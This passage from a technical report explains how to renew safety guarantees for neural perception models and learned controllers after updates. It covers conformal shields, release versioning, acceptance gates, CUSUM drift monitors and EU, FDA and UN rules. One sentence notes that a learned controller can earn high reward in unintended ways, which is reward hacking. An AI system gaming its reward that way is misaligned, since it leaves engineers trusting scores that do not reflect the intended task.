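The experiments use values of λ from 0.1 to 0.3 and up to 30 steps. Even with λ at 0.1, the bound after 30 steps is 96%, which is almost no guarantee. To keep the bound below 10%, λ would have to be about 0.0035.

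With imperfect perception, one would expect each permitted action to be acceptable with at least the coverage probability of the conformal sets. The paper does not prove this, because the shield changes which states the system visits, and the calibration data were collected before the shield was in use. The paper suggests collecting new data with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but leaves studying this procedure to future work.

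The researchers tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot, equipped with a camera, rather than on an aircraft on a taxiway. They took 5,500 images, used 15% for calibration and another 15% for testing, and divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states. They measured how often each state produced each prediction set and used these frequencies in a Markov model of the shielded robot.

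The conformal shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than a shield that used only the network's single best estimate. With 95% coverage, it also made the robot more likely to complete the run. With coverage of 99% or more, the prediction sets were so large that the robot often got stuck and completed fewer runs than with the simpler shield. The 825 test images provide only about 55 per state, so the model could easily omit a rare but dangerous prediction set.

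### What an update changes in a shielded system

The shield depends on the states, actions, dynamics, unsafe states and λ, but not on the network. An update that changes only the weights therefore requires a new conformal threshold but not a new shield. The engineers also have to measure how often each prediction set now occurs and run the model checker again, because the new network may leave the system stuck more often. In the taxiing study, each of these runs took 1.5 seconds or less. The engineers need a new shield only if the update adds or redefines states, or comes with a change to the dynamics or to what counts as unsafe.

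For the waypoint robot, a shield and a perception contract work well together. Suppose the robot waits whenever its prediction set contains "collision course", and the engineers set a separate threshold for that class. If the sets include "collision course" for at least 90% of real collision courses, then d is at least 0.9. This satisfies the contract for any r, so the robot meets its safety requirement however poor the network is.

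After an update, the engineers would only have to recalibrate that threshold, using the higher rank that guarantees coverage for a single calibration set. They would not have to change the controller or the shield.

A bad update would then slow the robot down. If the new network could not tell collision courses from harmless encounters at all, the robot would wait at 90% of both, and the average trip would take 23 time units instead of 12.3. The engineers would notice the delay within a few dozen trips, but they could need hundreds of trips to establish that the collision rate had risen from 3% to 10%.

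The guarantee still depends on calibration data that resemble the collision courses the robot meets. If the data no longer resemble those courses, coverage can fall without making the robot noticeably slower, so the engineers need new labelled encounters from time to time, even when they have no update to release.

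## Releasing the new model and controller together

A renewed guarantee covers one specific network running with one specific controller. If a robot installs only part of an update, or installs the right files with the wrong settings, the proof does not apply to the system it is running. Engineers can prevent this by treating the network, the controller and the evidence behind the guarantee as a single release.

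### One version for the whole guarantee

The controller that Calinescu and colleagues describe takes three inputs: the network's prediction, the results of the run-time checks on that prediction, and information about the robot itself. The checks therefore have to be released with the network. A complete release for the waypoint robot would contain the following parts.

| Part | What the engineers record |
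|---|---|
| Network | Final weights in the format the robot runs, the scaling of the five inputs, the order of the output classes |
| Run-time checks | The constant used for temperature scaling, the confidence threshold of 0.8, the robustness distance of 0.05 and the bound used to test it |
| Test data | Examples and labels, where they came from, how many earlier networks the team tested on them |
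| Error estimates | Counts for each true class and check result, with confidence intervals |
| System model | The Markov model, including the 80% chance of finding a vehicle and the 25% chance that it is on a collision course |
| Requirements | P[¬collision U done] ≥ 0.9 |
| Controller | The probability of waiting after each combination of prediction and check result |
| Tools | Versions of the model checker and the search program |

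The requirement is written in the model checker's notation, where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". It requires a probability of at least 0.9 that no collision happens until the trip is done.

The engineers compute a hash of each part of the release, list the hashes in one file, and use that file's hash as the version number. When the robot starts, it recomputes the hashes of the parts it carries, which need not include the test data, and does not drive if any hash differs from the one listed.

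The release should also include the model's settings. Mouzouni tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning switched off, and it needed larger answer sets than GPT-4.1 on all five of his benchmarks. He concludes that such a result describes a model in a particular configuration.

The robot can store a new release beside the current one, then switch to it while parked by changing a single setting. If the download fails halfway, the old release is still complete.

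### When the parts do not match

The table shows the four possible pairings for the one-waypoint robot. The old controller waits only after alarms, and the new one also waits after 30% of "no collision course" predictions.

| Network | Controller | Probability of no collision | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.972 | 12.3 |
| New | Old | 0.895 | 11.0 |
| Old | New | 0.975 | 14.3 |
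| New | New | 0.905 | 12.7 |

The new network with the old controller is the only combination that breaks the requirement of 0.9. Someone watching the robot probably wouldn't notice, because it would just seem faster. If the two files have to arrive separately, the new controller should come first.

Some updates are unsafe whether the model or the controller is released first. In the published robot model, class 1 means "collision course" and class 2 means the opposite. Suppose a new training script swaps the two numbers. The network is as accurate as before, so a test script that uses the new numbering doesn't reveal a problem. But the old controller now waits for harmless vehicles and drives into the ones it should avoid, which raises the chance of a collision on each trip from 2.8% to 35%.

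A missing check result can also be dangerous. In the DeepDECS model, every check result starts out as "passed". If the robot's software copied this default and the confidence check crashed, the controller would treat every prediction as confirmed, and the risk would rise as it did with the overconfident network described earlier. Counting a missing result as a failure is safer, but a robot that waits after every unconfirmed prediction would then wait whenever a vehicle was near.

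In a fleet, some robots will run the old release while others try the new one. This is safe if each robot has a matching model and controller, but every operating record needs the version number. If 18 robots have a network that detects 90.5% of collision courses and two have one that detects 55%, the combined figure is 87%, which hides the low detection rate of the two.

### Rolling back

The engineers should keep a complete copy of the previous release and restore all of it if the new one causes trouble. Restoring only the network would pair it with a controller synthesised for the new network.

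Rolling back to the old release restores its guarantee only if the guarantee's assumptions still hold. If the team updated the network because the warehouse had changed, the old release may be no safer than the new one. The robot then needs the fallback described earlier, which is to wait whenever a vehicle is near. The engineers should also test the rollback on a real robot before they need it, since a change in a file format or a sensor driver can stop old software from starting.

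### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer can check much of the evidence without repeating the whole process. Running the released network on part of the test set should reproduce the recorded predictions. The probabilities for each true class should add up to one, and the model checker should give the stated result for the released model and parameters. These checks would catch the mistakes, described earlier, in the published DeepDECS example and robot model.

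The reviewer should also ask for:

- the result at the cautious end of the confidence intervals, as well as at the measured rates;
- the number of networks the team tested on the same data, including those it rejected;
- the rule for choosing one controller from the set that synthesis produced, and the date when the team fixed it;
- a comparison of the new pair with the old pair on the same recent data;
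- a record of a successful rollback.

### An acceptance gate

An acceptance gate is a rule that an update ships only if the guarantee can be established for the final weights. Work on neural controllers gives a clear example. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, study controllers of the form

η = φ(Wη + Uy + b), u = Ky + Vη + d.

Here y is the measurement, u is the command, η is a list of hidden values, and φ is a simple function such as ReLU. The other letters are the trained weights. Ordinary layered networks are a special case. In general, η appears on both sides of the first equation, so the controller must solve that equation at every step. The equation might have no solution or several, but it has exactly one solution if the absolute values in each row of W add up to less than 1. Training can enforce this condition by moving W back to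 the nearest matrix that satisfies it after each adjustment.

The certificate is a matrix P for which the quantity xᵀPx, a measure of how far the system's state x is from its target, shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. Once the controller's weights are fixed, finding P is a convex problem, which standard software can solve reliably. Finding the weights and P together is much harder, so Calafiore and El Ghaoui propose training the controller in simulation, freezing its weights, and then searching for P. If the search fails, the engineer retrains with a penalty for violating the certificate's conditions, changes the network's design, or starts again from a linear controller that already has a certificate. The guarantee doesn't depend on the training method, because the proof uses only the final weights.

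Their worked example is a system whose state grows by 20% at each step without control, and a controller with two hidden values. A related certificate limits the total cost of deviations and control effort to 1.3006 times the square of the starting state, about 21% above the exact cost of 1.0744 times the square. The certificate holds if the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix is zero or less, and in the example it is −0.00002. Because this margin is so small, rounding the weights to 8 bits after the test could invalidate the certificate, and the engineer would have to look for another.

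Calafiore and El Ghaoui did not train the controller in this example, so the example demonstrates the certificate but does not test the cycle of training and retraining. They certify a controller, not a perception model. The measurement y is an exact linear function of the true state, with no camera or classifier in between, and they leave margins for disturbances to future work. Passing their gate would therefore give no assurance about an update to the waypoint robot's collision classifier.

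For that robot, the gate is a run of the model checker with the released controller parameters and the least favourable error rates within their confidence intervals. In Calafiore and El Ghaoui's gate, the certificate is a proof, so an engineer can submit any number of controllers without increasing the risk of accepting a bad one. A gate based on test data, like the robot's, can pass a bad network by luck, so a team that retrains until a network passes needs the stricter limits for repeated testing described earlier.

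Results near the limit are also unstable. Mouzouni split his data into calibration and test halves in 100 different ways and measured how many answers a set needed for 90% coverage. For GPT-4.1-nano on school mathematics, one answer was enough in 82 splits, and two were needed in the other 18. Each of the other five combinations of model and task he tried gave the same result in every split. A gate that accepted a model only if one answer was enough would have passed or failed GPT-4.1-nano partly by chance.

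### Linking the design models to the shield

An acceptance gate works only if somebody knows that a change has happened and which results it affects. A mechanic who fits a heavier battery may not realise that a safety calculation depends on the robot's mass. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, propose software that tracks these dependencies. It links the system's design models to a learned controller and to the shield that corrects the controller's unsafe commands, so that a design change triggers checks and updates to both the controller and the shield.

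The software applies two tests. Safety depends on the first, which checks that the shield's range of possible commands, dynamics model and set of safe states agree with the current design models. If they don't, the software recalculates them directly. The second test protects the performance of the learned controller. The controller's weights have no readable connection to the design, so the engineers set minimum scores for its behaviour, such as how often it reaches its goal. If it falls short, they fine-tune it, retrain it from scratch or redesign it, in increasing order of effort.

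Stolz and colleagues tried this on a simulated unicycle, a simple vehicle that can speed up, brake and turn. It had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles placed at random. The shield requires the distance to each obstacle to be at least the braking distance,

mv² / (2F),

where m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the greatest braking force. At first m is 1 and F is 2, so at a speed of 2 the vehicle needs 1 unit of distance to stop. If F drops to 0.5, it needs 4. A shield that still assumes 1 would start braking far too late.

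They trained controllers with the five best training settings from a search of 100, then varied the braking force and the accelerating force from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6. For each value, they ran every controller 100 times under four arrangements:

| Shield | Controller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Collisions, mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle |
| Updated | Old | No collisions at any value tested |
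| Updated | Fine-tuned for a tenth of the original training | Better at reaching the goal with strong acceleration, little difference elsewhere |
| Updated | Retrained from scratch | Much the same as fine-tuning |

Updating the shield was therefore enough to restore safety, and usually enough to keep the vehicle useful. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. It restricted the controller less when they were strong, and the vehicle then reached its goal more often.

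The number of interventions was a poor measure of the controller's performance. With a lighter vehicle or stronger acceleration, the shield intervened more often, but the controller performed as well as before or better. The median reward per run revealed most of the cases where performance had fallen. Stolz and colleagues recommend combining it with task-specific measures, because a learned controller can earn a high reward in unintended ways.

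This was an easy test of the framework. The only design model was the simulator, so checking the shield meant comparing three numbers. The simulation had no noise, and each change was known exactly and in place before the vehicle set off. On a real vehicle, someone has to measure brake wear before any software can account for it. If the brakes weaken while the vehicle is close to an obstacle, the updated shield may have no safe command available. Stolz and colleagues expect retraining to matter more in complex systems.

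They did not test an update to a perception model, and their controller receives the true state. But engineers could use the same kind of links for the waypoint robot. The error estimates depend on the weights, the run-time checks and the test data. The model checker's result depends on the error estimates, the Markov model and the controller parameters. If the software records these links, replacing the weights file marks the error estimates and the old result as out of date, and the team cannot build a release until it renews both.

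### Watching for drift between updates

After a release, the network stays the same, but the conditions it operates in may change. Some signs of change can be measured without labels. For example, if the old network's measured error rates still hold, the robot should raise an alarm for 39% of nearby vehicles, and 57% of predictions should pass the confidence check. Calinescu and colleagues suggest watching for check results that worsen over time, as a sign that the network is receiving unfamiliar inputs, but they leave this to future work.

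These signals can reveal a large change. If the network deteriorated to the error rates that Fan and Lin give for changed surroundings, the share of alarms would fall from 39% to 14%. Smaller changes can cancel out in the share of alarms. If detection of collision courses fell from 90.5% to 60% while false alarms rose from 22.4% to 32.6%, the share would stay at 39%, but the probability of a collision-free trip would fall to 0.883.

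The monitor therefore needs some labelled encounters. The robot can often label them itself by recording the other vehicle's path and calculating afterwards whether the two would have collided. The same records show what share of vehicles are on a collision course. If this share rises from 25% to more than about 63%, the old network and controller no longer meet the requirement, even if the network gets no worse.

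Repeated checking causes false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run once an hour, would average more than one a day. A sequential test avoids this by accumulating evidence across encounters. A standard choice is the cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

The engineers choose the normal miss rate, 9.5%, and a higher rate they want to detect, such as 20%. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. Each time the network misses a collision course, the monitor multiplies the score by 0.20/0.095, or 2.11. Each time the network detects one, the monitor multiplies the score by 0.80/0.905, or 0.88. If the score falls below 1, the monitor resets it to 1, so that a long period of good performance doesn't delay the response to a later decline. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold A.

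If the errors are independent and the miss rate is still 9.5% or lower, the average number of collision courses before a false alarm is at least the alarm threshold, A. With a threshold of 100,000, that is about seven weeks of continuous driving. The delay before a real alarm is roughly ln A divided by the average increase in the score's logarithm per collision course. If the miss rate rises to 20%, the alarm comes after about 230 collision courses, or just under three hours of driving. If it rises to 45%, the alarm comes after about 43, or half an hour.

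The 9.5% is an estimate, so the engineers should use the upper end of its confidence interval, 10.3%, as the normal rate. They should also count repeated observations of the same vehicle as one encounter. Otherwise, one slow vehicle that the network keeps misreading could set off the alarm.

### While the guarantee is in doubt

The robot needs a planned response for the time between an alarm and a repair. Stopping completely after every alarm would be expensive and might tempt operators to switch off the monitor. Using two alarm thresholds allows a milder response when the first is crossed.

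When the score reaches 1,000, the robot could switch to a controller that also waits after half of all "no collision course" predictions, which makes trips about a third longer. If the network were performing as expected, false switches would happen on average no more than about once in 12 hours of driving. If the miss rate had risen to 45% with false alarms unchanged, the robot would switch after about 20 minutes, and the cautious controller would still meet the requirement, while the original would not.

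When the score reaches 100,000, the robot could call an engineer and begin to wait whenever a vehicle is near. The engineers should verify both fallback controllers in advance and include them in the release, so that nobody has to design one during an incident. They should return the robot to normal operation only after measuring the error rates again, because a few good hours are weak evidence that the problem has gone.

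### How the law treats model changes

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to establish, through a conformity assessment, that the systems meet its requirements. DATUREX's *Recital 128* reproduces the passage in the Act's preamble on later changes. Under this passage, a system counts as new and needs a new assessment if its intended purpose changes or if another change, such as a new software architecture, may affect its compliance. Changes that come from a system continuing to learn in service are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed at the start.

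This exception describes systems that adapt automatically, so it does not clearly cover a network that engineers retrain in the office and then install. The definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3 of the Act is more helpful, because it covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. A provider could use a perception contract to describe a planned change precisely. For example, it could state that it will install only networks for which d + r/3 is at least 0.889, and specify how it will measure d and r. It is uncertain whether authorities would accept this. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

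The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products covered by EU product law. Systems already in service by then are subject to these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a major update could make them apply to an older robot. For motor vehicles, civil aviation and railways, the Act leaves most of the detail to sector-specific laws.

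In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows medical device manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. Under the guidance it finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended modifications, the procedure for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission, though other changes may need one.

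For road vehicles, United Nations Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates and to determine whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. In aviation, manufacturers commonly follow the software standard DO-178C, which calls for an analysis of what each change affects. Its supplement DO-333 explains how formal methods can provide some of the evidence, but does not require them.

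None of these rules requires a formal proof for every model update. A manufacturer can usually rely on testing and documented procedures. But if its original safety case included a proof, the manufacturer has to renew that proof after an update or replace it with other evidence.
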